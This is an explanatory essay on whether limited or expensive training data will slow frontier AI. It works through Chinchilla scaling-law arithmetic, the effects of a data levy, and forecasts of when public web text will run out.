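# Whether scarce or costly training data will slow frontier AI

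## What training data is, what it costs, and how it could limit progress

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers feed it text that people mostly wrote for other reasons, such as web pages, books, computer code and scientific papers, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its predictions improve. This text is its training data. For years the most capable models, called frontier models, got better as developers bought more chips and fed in more text, and the text cost them almost nothing. This may not continue, because the public web holds a finite amount of human writing, and many of the people who own the writing want payment or want developers to leave it alone. Whether these limits will slow progress in frontier models, and whether a law that made data more expensive would slow it further, depends on what data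 does in training and what developers can use instead.

### From text to a trained model

Before training a model, developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that a token averages about 0.8 English words, so a trillion tokens is roughly as much text as eleven million novels.

The model itself is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, the training procedure compares this guess with the token that actually came next, and every parameter moves slightly in the direction that would have made the guess better. The average error is the loss, and lower is better. One full pass through the training set is an epoch. (Epoch AI, the research institute that published the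 Villalobos paper, has nothing to do with the term.)

Post-training comes after pretraining and uses much smaller, purpose-made datasets. The model learns partly by imitating example answers and partly through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and an automatic or expert-written check scores the attempts. A growing share of recent gains has come from this stage and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A shortage of web text therefore affects pretraining first and post-training only indirectly.

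Compute is the arithmetic done during training, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the usual estimate. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find the adjustments takes about four more per parameter. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between training a larger model on less text and a smaller one on more.

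### The Chinchilla formula

The standard answer to that choice comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the losses. A formula of this kind is a scaling law, and this one goes by the name of the model they built to test their results, Chinchilla:

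L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^α is the penalty for limited model size, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited training text. Both penalties shrink slowly as N and D grow. With β at 0.28, a developer needs about twelve times as many tokens to halve the data penalty.

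Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used roughly the same compute but had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The formula gives Gopher a size penalty of about 0.05 and a data penalty of about 0.25, compared with about 0.08 and 0.16 for Chinchilla. Shrinking the model therefore added about 0.03 to the predicted loss, while the extra text cut it by about 0.09. Chinchilla also did better in testing, scoring 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should scale model size and tokens in equal proportion, which in practice meant about 20 tokens per parameter. A mix of model size and data that reaches a given loss with the least compute is called compute-optimal.

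The published constants are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 alone inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a training set of 100 billion tokens. The original constants also imply about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues used 20. The refit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which imply about 20. Chinchilla's data penalty was about twice its size penalty under the published constants, but the two are nearly equal under the refitted ones. The choice of fit therefore substantially changes the estimate of how much remaining error more text could remove.

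The formula also doesn't estimate the value of reading the same text twice. All the runs behind it used less than one epoch of data, so D stands for both the tokens a model processes and unique data, the distinct tokens in the set. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them, but predicts large runs from small ones badly, and does worse as the gap in compute widens. Loss measures only how well a model predicts text, and the formula leaves out post-training, where a model can gain a great deal of useful ability.

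Developers also don't follow the 20-to-1 ratio of tokens to parameters. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that will run its model billions of times prefers a small one, which is cheaper to run, and makes up for the size by training it on more text. Meta's Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter. This practice uses much more text than the formula recommends, but if text became scarce, developers could go back to training larger models on fewer tokens, though those models would cost more to run.

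### Where the data comes from

OpenAI released its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under the European Union's AI Act, reports "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text. That is the highest range on the form, so the real figure could be far higher. The sources listed in the summary cover all three supplies of data that matter here.

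Some training data is public text that anyone can copy free of charge. OpenAI used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, along with pages that its own crawler collected. A second kind is existing work that a developer must license, such as a publisher's archive. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) gives the example of HarperCollins, which licensed non-fiction books to Microsoft at $5,000 a title, with half going to the author. (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas work at Open Data Labs, which has an interest in data being traded, though their list of deals draws on public reports.) OpenAI says that its partnerships are broad and can include access to archives, but that it does not pursue them "solely for access to publicly available data". It apparently sees no reason to pay for what it can crawl. A third kind is new data made to order. OpenAI and its vendors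 worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work. According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, buyers of such data usually pay as they would for consulting, with an hourly rate for the expert and a fee for the platform that finds and manages the experts.

Two other sources on OpenAI's list, user conversations and synthetic data, don't fit neatly into any of these supplies. OpenAI gets the conversations as a by-product of its service. Synthetic data is data that a model writes, rewrites or selects. Its main expense is compute, and OpenAI uses it partly to fill in subjects where specialised data is scarce. It might substitute for the other supplies, but how well it can do so has to be tested by experiment.

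Text that is free to use can still be expensive to write. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training sets of 64 models from scratch. They assumed 30 words a minute, with no time to think, at $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even so, the text would usually have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training run. At their rates, a trillion tokens would cost about $1.7 billion. Good writing costs far more. The fifteenth edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica cost $32 million for some 40 million words, or about 80 cents a word. At that rate, a trillion tokens would cost about $640 billion.

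This estimate is a replacement cost, and a licence should normally be much cheaper. The works already exist, and data is nonrival, meaning that one firm's use leaves just as much for the next. An author who has finished a book loses nothing by letting a developer copy it, unless the model then competes with the book. The estimate does show that nobody is going to commission a replacement for the web. Commissioned data makes sense in post-training, where a small amount can make a large difference.

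### What a shortage can mean

People who talk about running out of data can mean different things. Sometimes they mean that the data does not exist. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition, and projected that developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032. A less obvious shortage is of text that nobody had a reason to write, such as a full record of how an accountant tracks down an error in a set of books.

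Some data exists but is closed to developers. In *The AI revolution is running out of data*, a December 2024 feature for Nature, Nicola Jones reported on an audit of the web sources that developers use most. The share of tokens that site owners had put off limits to crawlers rose from under 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024. Private messages and company records are even less accessible because their owners never published them.

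Even when a developer can buy the data, the sale may fall through. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that a buyer can't judge a dataset without looking at it, and may copy it in the process.

Laws can change both how much text developers can use and what it costs. A right to opt out lets owners close off text that was free to use. A data levy, meaning any charge the law puts on using data for training (a tax, a compulsory licence fee, a duty to buy licences), puts a price on text that was free. A compulsory licence can also open text that was closed, because the owner can no longer refuse. So a levy could in principle give developers more text to train on, at a higher cost.

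### Constraint or shift

If data becomes scarce or expensive, the result could be a constraint, which lowers the rate at which capability grows. It could also be a shift, which leaves that rate unchanged but causes a one-time delay, a change of inputs, or a change in who develops the models and where.

A one-time delay and a lasting slowdown are easy to confuse over short periods. If one policy delays all progress by six months, once, and another cuts the rate of progress by 10%, the delay looks five times worse after one year. After five years, each policy has set progress back by half a year. After ten years, the slowdown has set it back by a full year, and the loss keeps growing. Someone who looked only at the first year or two would mistake the delay for the bigger problem.

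If the training text stays at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens while the model grows without limit, the formula's size penalty vanishes but its data penalty remains, so the loss never falls below about 1.85. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that with a stock of 300 trillion tokens, larger models could deliver gains equivalent to using up to about 100 times more compute before progress levelled off.

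Villalobos told Nature that ten times as much data would allow only about three more years of scaling, because training sets were more than doubling in size each year. By the same arithmetic, a law that closed off nine-tenths of the text would bring the limit about three years nearer. Scaling would slow only when developers reached the limit, and only if they had not found something else to train on by then.

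Whether scarce or costly data slows progress depends largely on how much extra compute or labour it takes to make up for a given loss of data, and at what cost. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue for treating data as an input alongside capital, labour and technology, but concede that nobody has measured these rates of substitution. Expensive data would lead developers to use more of the other inputs if those are good substitutes, and would constrain progress if they are not. There is also a middle case, in which plenty of text is for sale but at a price high enough to slow progress by leaving less money for chips. In 2024, though, the leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, so data prices could have risen a lot before making much difference to the total.

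A price on training data can also change which developers stay at the frontier without changing how fast it advances. Kandpal and Raffel compared the replacement cost of the training data with annual revenue at ten organisations. The cost exceeded 10% of revenue at eight, including three where it exceeded total revenue. A charge that large would drive out poorer developers, or send them to a country that didn't impose it, while the richest carried on.

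No single kind of evidence settles whether scarce or costly data will slow frontier AI. Scaling laws show how a shortage would affect loss if training methods stayed the same, but methods will change. Forecasts can estimate when a shortage will occur, but not how developers will respond. Training experiments isolate cause and effect, although usually in models far smaller than frontier ones. Market prices show what developers will pay for data, but much less about how they would manage without it. Privacy law has raised the cost of data for firms, most of which were not building frontier models. Proposals for a levy specify who would pay and for what, but there will be no results to measure until one takes effect.

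## What scaling laws predict when data becomes dearer

The Chinchilla formula adds its size penalty to its data penalty, so a developer who loses some text can make up for it with a larger model, which takes more compute. The substitution works well at first, then quite suddenly stops working. We can use the formula to calculate where that happens and what a developer would do if the text were available but expensive.

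### Replacing text with a larger model

Start from the compute-optimal mix. Training takes 6ND FLOP, so adding 1% to the model's size costs as much compute as adding 1% to its text. If one of these reduced the loss more than the other, the developer could save money by shifting towards it. At the cheapest mix they must therefore be equally useful, which gives the condition

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The size penalty and the data penalty together make up the reducible loss. With the published constants, where α is 0.34 and β is 0.28, the size penalty is 45% of that loss and the data penalty is 55%.

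If a developer had half as much training text, the data penalty would grow by a factor of 2^0.28, or 1.21, from 55% to 67% of the original total. To keep the loss the same, the size penalty would have to fall from 45% to 33%, about 74% of its former value. This penalty shrinks slowly as models grow, so the model would have to be (1/0.74)^(1/0.34), or about 2.4, times as large. Training it on half as many tokens would take only about 1.2 times the original compute.

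Losing three quarters is much worse. The data penalty rises to 81% of the original total, which leaves 19% for the size penalty. The model has to be about 12 times as large, and training it takes 3.1 times the compute. If the developer keeps cutting, the data penalty eventually uses up the whole allowance by itself. This happens when the text has shrunk by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

which is about 8.5. With less than roughly one ninth of the original text, no model is large enough to reach the old loss. (Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, puts the limit at about tenfold.)

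The 2024 refit by Besiroglu and colleagues implies that data is slightly harder to replace than the original fit suggested. Reaching the same loss with half the text takes a model 2.5 times as large and 1.26 times the compute. With a quarter of the text, it takes a model 17 times as large and 4.3 times the compute. Below about one seventh of the text, no increase in model size can make up for the missing data.

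These figures assume that the developer was already using text sparingly, but many developers don't. The refitted formula predicts that a model with 34 billion parameters could match the loss of Meta's Llama 3 8B with about 650 billion tokens instead of 15 trillion, and less than a fifth of the training compute. This estimate is rough because Meta used different data and a ratio of tokens to parameters far higher than Hoffmann and colleagues tested. But it suggests that developers could use much less text without making worse models.

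A developer who makes up for missing text with a larger model also pays more each time someone uses it, since a model 2.4 times as large costs 2.4 times as much to run. In the example where the developer loses half the text, the extra running cost overtakes the extra training cost once the model has processed about 45% as many tokens as the original training set contained. A popular model would reach that point quickly. Replacing text therefore probably costs a commercial developer more than the training figures show, with most of the cost coming after training.

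### How firm the limit is

The replacement limit depends only on the two exponents, α and β. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to C4, a different collection of web text, and got 0.353 for both, which again gives a limit of about one seventh. Statistical error in the refit also makes little difference, because moving either exponent by one standard error keeps the limit between 1/6.6 and 1/7.8.

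*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) lists exponents for three recent families of models, with α between 0.18 and 0.25 and β between 0.21 and 0.23. With these exponents, a larger model can compensate for at most an 18-fold to 36-fold cut in training text, and compensating for a fourfold cut takes only 1.7 to 2.0 times the compute. If frontier models resemble these families, larger models can replace much more text than the Chinchilla constants suggest.

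*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that changes to a model's design or its data alter the coefficients, A and B, but not the exponents. If so, a better training method could reduce the amount of text a developer needs, but wouldn't change the fraction of it that a larger model can replace. This is a hypothesis, and the variation in exponents across model families is some evidence against it. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of the field, lists how sensitive the exponents are to data and architecture as an open problem.

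Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, tested how errors in parameter counts affect the Chinchilla fit. The original counts were ambiguous, with interpretations differing by up to 15.2%, but refitting with each interpretation left the recommended 20 tokens per parameter nearly unchanged. When they deliberately distorted the counts by adding or subtracting a constant of up to about 40 million parameters, nearly the size of the smallest model, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. Combined with the refitted β, that would put the replacement limit anywhere from 5-fold to 17-fold. The 20-to-1 rule is therefore more robust than the exponents that determine the limit.

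Predictions also depend on the form of the formula. Chinchilla adds the two penalties, so it treats the benefit of more text as independent of model size. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula that links the two penalties. On a large public set of training runs, that formula's error when predicting runs with more data was less than half that of the Chinchilla form (0.88 against 1.98), although the two were about equally accurate on the most distant predictions.

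Another alternative, from Bryant and Liu's *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), is less favourable to developers. It adds a penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model is so large relative to its data that it memorises examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new text. Their formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests of extrapolation. It implies that each amount of unique data has a best model size, and that larger models do worse even with unlimited compute. The Chinchilla formula can't represent this because its loss always falls as the model grows. If Bryant and Liu are right, the very large models needed to make up for losing three quarters or more of the text may not work as well as the simple calculation implies.

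Researchers have also badly misjudged the value of data before. *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts that the 2020 scaling laws implied model size should grow much faster than training text. A developer with ten times the compute was supposed to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed this partly to how the earlier runs adjusted their parameters. Training normally makes smaller adjustments towards the end of a run, but the earlier work used one schedule for runs of every length, which made the shorter runs look worse than they should have. Correcting this changed the advice to increasing both model size and text about 3.2 times for the same increase in compute. Given that history, it seems sensible to treat the replacement limit as only roughly ten.

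### Putting a price on each token

Suppose that developers can still use all the text they like, but a law charges them p for every token in a training run. Let c be the cost of one FLOP. Each token takes 6N FLOP, so it costs 6cN in compute plus p in levy, and the whole run costs

(6cN + p)D

The developer wants to reach a given loss as cheaply as possible. Adding 1% to the model's size adds 1% to the compute bill, 6cND, and leaves the levy alone. Adding 1% to the text adds 1% to the whole cost. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on size must reduce the loss by as much as the last dollar spent on text:

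(αA/N^α) / (6cND) = (βB/D^β) / ((6cN + p)D)

Multiplying both sides by the total cost and dividing by the size term gives

1 + p/(6cN) = (βB/D^β) / (αA/N^α)

The fraction on the left, p/(6cN), is the levy on a token divided by the cost of the compute used on it. When p is zero, the equation reduces to the compute-optimal condition. As p rises, the developer accepts a larger data penalty and compensates by reducing the size penalty.

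If the levy equals the compute bill after the developer has adjusted, the left side of the equation is 2. With the published constants, the data penalty then makes up 71% of the reducible loss and the size penalty 29%. The developer uses 60% less text and trains a model 3.6 times as large, so compute rises by about 45%. Adding the levy doubles the bill, bringing the total cost to 2.9 times the original. With the refitted constants, text falls by 55%, compute rises by 39% and the total cost is 2.8 times the original.

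The adjustment saves a lot of money. If the developer had kept the original mix, the same levy would have been 3.6 times the old compute bill, bringing the total to 4.6 times the original cost.

If a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP (a round number for illustration), training a model with a trillion parameters costs about $6 in compute per million tokens. A levy of $6 per million tokens would put its developer in this position, and would raise $60 million on a training set of 10 trillion tokens.

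The calculation unrealistically treats all text as equally good. A developer who has to pay the same amount for every token will drop the worst ones first. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues in which better data lowered the ideal number of tokens per parameter. So a flat charge on mixed web text would probably do less harm than the formula predicts, at least while there was low-quality text left to drop. A law that closed off the best text, or made it more expensive, could do more harm than you would expect from the number of tokens lost.

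### Why model size and data are complements

Economists have a standard measure of how easily one input replaces another, the elasticity of substitution. It tells us by what percentage the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%, with output held constant. Hao and Merrill derive it for the Chinchilla formula and get about 0.76. At the compute-optimal mix it works out as

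1 / (1 + (α + β)/2)

and it ranges from about 0.75 when text is very scarce to 0.78 when text is plentiful. So if an extra token becomes 10% more expensive relative to an extra parameter, the developer will use about 7% fewer tokens per parameter.

If the elasticity is above one, data takes up a shrinking share of the budget as its price rises, and a developer could move away from data almost entirely. If it is below one, the developer cuts back on data by less than the price has risen, so data takes up a growing share. In that case, no amount of one input can make up for losing nearly all of the other, which is why the replacement limit exists. Economists call such inputs complements.

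Model size and data can replace each other over a moderate range even though they are complements. An elasticity of 0.76 is still consistent with replacing half the text with a fifth more compute. Hao and Merrill simplify further in the rest of their paper by treating the two as perfect complements, with an elasticity of zero, so that extra size adds nothing without extra text. This assumption is much stricter than the Chinchilla formula supports.

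*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses a slightly higher elasticity between compute and data, 0.83. But that number was chosen to fit scaling laws, so it isn't a second measurement. Studies of how firms responded to privacy law provide separate evidence, based on actual purchases.

The elasticity also covers only two inputs, model size and data. It does not measure how easily a developer could replace web text with synthetic data, expert work or a better training method, so it can be low even when web text is easy to replace in these ways.

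### From higher cost to lost time

A cost increase matters less in a field where budgets and technology are improving quickly. Suppose that a levy makes it k times as expensive to reach a given loss, and that the effective inputs available to developers grow g-fold each year. After t years they have g^t times as much to work with, so they catch up when g^t = k. The delay is

t = ln k / ln g

Hao and Merrill take their growth rates from Epoch AI, which estimated in May 2026 that training compute was growing fivefold a year. With g = 5 and k = 2.9, the delay is about eight months. The table applies the published Chinchilla constants to levies of different sizes.

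| Levy, relative to the compute bill after adjustment | Text used, relative to before | Compute, relative to before | Total cost, relative to before | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 86% | 101% | 1.1 times | 3 weeks |
| One third | 65% | 107% | 1.4 times | 2.6 months |
| Equal | 40% | 145% | 2.9 times | 8 months |
| Three times | 23% | 399% | 16 times | 21 months |

The delay is quite sensitive to g, so a levy that seems harmless during a boom could be a serious burden if growth slows. Compute grows partly because budgets rise and partly because hardware improves, giving 1.37 times as many FLOP per dollar each year. Better algorithms add another factor of about three. If budgets stopped growing but hardware and algorithms kept improving at these rates, g would be 4.1 and the same levy would cause a delay of nine months. If algorithms stalled as well, g would be 1.37 and the delay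 would be more than three years.

The delay stays the same from year to year only if k does, which requires the levy to keep pace with compute spending. A levy fixed in dollars per token would matter less over time. If compute grows fivefold a year and developers split the increase evenly between model size and training text, models grow about 2.2-fold a year. Allowing for cheaper hardware, the compute used on each token then costs about 1.6 times as much every year. Relative to that cost, a fixed levy would halve in about 17 months, and developers would make up some of the time they had lost. But if a levy made AI a worse investment, budgets would grow more slowly, g would fall, and the delay would keep getting longer.

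### When the supply of text stops growing

Unlike a fixed levy, a fixed stock of text slows progress more each year. Suppose two developers start at the compute-optimal mix and their compute grows fivefold each year. If one can always find more text, its reducible loss falls by 22% every year. If the other has to put all its new compute into a larger model trained on the same text, its reducible loss falls by 19% in the first year, 14% in the second, 9% in the third and only about 4% in the fifth.

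The two developers' results would be hard to tell apart for the first year or so, but the second developer's loss is approaching a floor. Even an infinitely large model would only take the second developer as far as the first gets with 50 times the original compute, which takes less than two and a half years at fivefold annual growth. (Villalobos and colleagues, using their own assumptions, estimated about a hundredfold.) Slow growth in the stock of text would help, but it wouldn't restore the old rate of progress. If the stock grew by 10% a year, the reducible loss would eventually fall by less than 3% a year, however much compute the developer bought.

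A developer in this position might also spend less on compute. In Hao and Merrill's model, a firm that has run out of text responds to cheaper chips by cutting its training budget, because it has no use for a larger model. Its best budget is proportional to D²/E, where D is the amount of text and E is the number of FLOP a dollar buys. Doubling the text would quadruple the budget, while doubling E would halve it. Hao and Merrill point out that if developers were short of text today, training compute would be growing faster than a profit-maximising firm would choose. Text may not be the limit yet, or developers may be overspending. The result also depends on assuming perfect complements and a monopolist firm, so I wouldn't read too much into it.

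These predictions are about loss, which isn't what people buy models for. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla beat Gopher on MMLU overall but did worse in four of the 57 subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. The two models also produced toxic text at almost the same rate. Two models with the same average loss could likewise perform differently on particular subjects, especially if one had seen far less text on some subject. And even if pretraining loss could fall no further, developers could still use post-training to improve their models.

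### Paying once and paying every time

The levy in these calculations applies each time a developer trains on a token, but most purchases don't work this way. A developer that buys a licence to an archive may be able to train several models on the archive.

If the developer pays a flat fee F for a whole corpus, the cost of a run becomes 6cND + F. The fee doesn't depend on N or D, so it doesn't change the cheapest mix of the two. The developer may decide that the corpus isn't worth F, but once it has bought the corpus, it has no reason to use less of the data. Bryant and Liu likewise find that when a developer already owns the data, the past expense changes the total cost but not the best model size and training length.

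The levy that matched the compute bill raised 1.45 times the original compute cost. If the developer paid the same sum as a flat fee, its first model would cost 2.45 times the original instead of 2.9 times, because it wouldn't need to build an oversized model to avoid the charge. If it used the corpus for ten models of the same size, the average cost would be 1.15 times the original. The average delay would fall from eight months to about one, and the owners of the text would receive as much as they would have from a single run under the levy.

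A charge per token also falls hardest on small models. The burden depends on p/(6cN), the ratio of the charge to the compute cost per token, so it grows as N shrinks. A levy equal to the compute cost per token of a trillion-parameter model would be a thousand times that of a billion-parameter model. Developers train many small models to test ideas before committing to a large one, and academics often train only small models. Unless the law exempted small runs, it could harm research more than the frontier models it targeted. A flat fee has a different problem, because a company that trains ten models pays the same as a company that trains one.

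Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as a token. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that "data" in a scaling law can mean unique examples, tokens processed or passes through the training set. If the charge is on unique tokens, a developer can reuse data without paying again, and Bryant and Liu find that when data is expensive, it is cheaper to collect less and train on it for more passes. With a charge on tokens processed, the second pass costs as much as the first, so a developer might as well buy fresh text. How much a charge on unique tokens would slow developers down therefore depends on how much a model can learn from repeated text.

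## Forecasts of when public text runs out, checked against what happened

Repeating text matters only if developers run short of new text. In 2022 and again in 2024, Villalobos and colleagues forecast when this would happen. For the 2024 forecast, they estimated how much usable text the public web holds and how fast training sets are growing, then calculated the year when training sets would be as large as that supply.

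### How much text there is

Villalobos and colleagues started by estimating the number of pages in Google's index, since developers can't collect pages that nobody can find. They took 100 words whose frequency in ordinary web text they knew and used the number of Google results for each to estimate the size of the index. For example, if a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also about 250 billion, with a 95% range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. By comparison, Common Crawl has only 75 billion distinct addresses.

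At about 7,000 bytes of text per average page and about 4 bytes per token, the total is about 440 trillion tokens. When Villalobos and colleagues ran the calculation with a range for each input, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens and a range of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

Most web text is too poor to train on, and the forecast assumed that developers would keep between 10% and 40% of it. It also assumed that repetition could stretch the remaining text by a factor of two to five. At the middle of both ranges, a developer keeps about a fifth of the text and gets the value of about three passes through it, or roughly 320 trillion tokens. The published summary gives a rounded figure of 300 trillion, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

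The 300 trillion figure represents roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens, each used about three times. The paper also gives a figure of 400 trillion for the year the stock runs out, because people will have written more by then. At 7% a year, the growth rate in the 2022 forecast, the stock would grow from 300 to 400 trillion in a little over four years.

### When demand catches up

In 2024 the largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens, and they had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If this continued, they would reach 400 trillion after

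ln(400/10) / ln(2.4) = 4.2 years

which is how the median date comes out at 2028.

Villalobos and colleagues made a second projection based on compute, because training sets can't keep growing unless compute does. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run that takes C FLOP should use √(20C/6) tokens. A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would therefore use about 410 trillion tokens, enough to exhaust the stock. They gave the two projections equal weight and got an 80% range of 2026 to 2032 for when the stock runs out.

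The first formula makes it easy to test the assumptions. The table changes one at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 130 trillion tokens instead of 510 trillion | 1.6 years earlier |
| Raw web text | 2,100 trillion tokens | 1.6 years later |
| Share worth keeping | 10% or 40% instead of 20% | 0.8 years earlier or later |
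| Repetition | None, instead of about threefold | 1.3 years earlier |
| Tokens per parameter | 5 times the compute-optimal ratio | 0.9 years earlier |
| Tokens per parameter | 100 times the compute-optimal ratio | 2.6 years earlier |
| Yearly growth of training sets | 3.7-fold instead of 2.4-fold | 1.4 years earlier |
| Yearly growth of training sets | 1.5-fold | 4.9 years later |

The forecast depends most on how fast demand grows. Doubling the stock of public text would delay the shortage by less than ten months, so even large errors in estimating the size of the web barely change the forecast. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding private text from closed platforms such as Facebook and from messaging apps could bring the total to 3,000 trillion raw tokens, but that using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Developers would also have to train on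 people's private messages, which would be a serious violation of privacy and probably illegal.

The tokens-per-parameter rows concern overtraining, which means training a small model on more text than the 20-to-1 rule recommends. With a fixed compute budget, using five times as many tokens per parameter requires √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. To see how far developers might overtrain, Villalobos and colleagues built a simple economic model of a profit-maximising firm whose customers want better answers and lower prices. The result depends heavily on how sensitive customers are to quality and price. With some values the firm keeps to the compute-optimal mix, and with others it overtrains a hundredfold, which would have exhausted the stock in 2025.

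I would treat the hundredfold case as an extreme. Meta overtrained its small Llama 3 8B model by nearly that much, but used the same 15 trillion tokens for the much larger 70B model. Developers can overtrain many small models on the same text, so overtraining uses up the stock only when they also do it in their largest runs.

### Why the date moved by four years

In the first forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues put the median date for running out of high-quality text in 2024. They estimated the stock at about 9 trillion words, or 11 trillion tokens, based on what developers were training on at the time. That was roughly half scraped web text and half books, papers, code and similar material.

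Two findings then changed the estimate. Carefully filtered web text turned out to train models better than hand-picked collections, which by their account raised the estimated stock about fivefold. Other researchers found that models could also learn from several passes through the same text, which raised it by another factor of two to five. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, the combined increase of 10 to 25 times delays the date by 2.6 to 3.7 years, which accounts for most of the move from 2024 to 2028. The delay would have been 4.4 to 6.1 years at the 2022 forecast's growth rate of about 1.7-fold a year, but training sets had started growing faster.

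The 2022 forecast was wrong about high-quality text. The top of its range was about 21 trillion tokens, but Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion in April 2025. The mistake was to assume that only the text developers were already using was good enough. The 2024 forecast could be wrong in the same way, because the share of the web worth keeping depends on how well developers can filter it.

Neither forecast predicted that AI progress would stop when the text ran out. In 2022 the team polled some of their colleagues and estimated about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. Tamay Besiroglu, a member of the team, told Fortune (2024) that there was "a serious bottleneck here", but the 2024 paper concluded that developers would probably get around it with synthetic data and more efficient training.

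### What developers have trained on since

The trend in the 2024 forecast implies training sets of about 24 trillion tokens in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. The table compares this trend with some of the largest training sets developers have disclosed. Data for the first two years come from Epoch AI's list of models, and data for the third come from DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

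| Year | Forecast trend | Disclosed training set |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 trillion tokens | 18 trillion (Qwen2.5) |
| 2025 | 24 trillion | 36 trillion (Qwen3) |
| 2026 | 58 trillion | 33 trillion (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) |

Developers were ahead of the forecast in 2025 and well behind it in 2026. Other reports from 2026 give smaller numbers. Nvidia used a corpus of 25 trillion tokens for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), and the American company Arcee trained its largest model on 17 trillion, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). (Epoch AI's list also has an entry of 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day has 23 trillion, so the larger number may well be an error in estimation.)

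Disclosed training sets grew only 1.8-fold in about two years, from Qwen2.5 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even at a faster 1.5-fold a year, a developer starting from 33 trillion tokens in 2026 wouldn't reach 400 trillion until about 2032, at the far end of the forecast range. But the leading companies mostly don't publish exact figures. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra, "more than 10 trillion tokens", is too low a minimum to rule out much. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but gives no figure.

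The disclosed totals also overstate how much human writing goes into a model. Our World in Data's *Datapoints used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) defines the figures it republishes from Epoch AI as counts of unique data points, but developers often report every token processed. The data table in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) appears to count one collection of 271 billion tokens five times, adding 1.35 trillion to the total. A growing part of the text is also synthetic. For the 20-trillion-token mix for Arcee's largest model, the company's data supplier generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, mostly by rewording web pages. The collection of web and question-answering text makes up only about a quarter of the 21.6 terabytes of data released with *K2-Horizon* (2026). Most of the rest is worked reasoning, rewritten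 text and made-up tasks.

Token counts also depend on how the text is split. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens, but its developers used a method that can combine several common words into one token. With the other methods they compared, the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens.

### How much compute the largest runs use

According to the forecast, public text would run short once training runs reached about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. As of July 2026, the largest known run listed by Epoch AI was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a hundredth of that size. At fivefold growth a year, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years, which gives 2028 when counted from Grok 4's release in July 2025. But a year after that release, no larger run was known, so known runs were already behind the pace needed to reach the forecast size by 2028.

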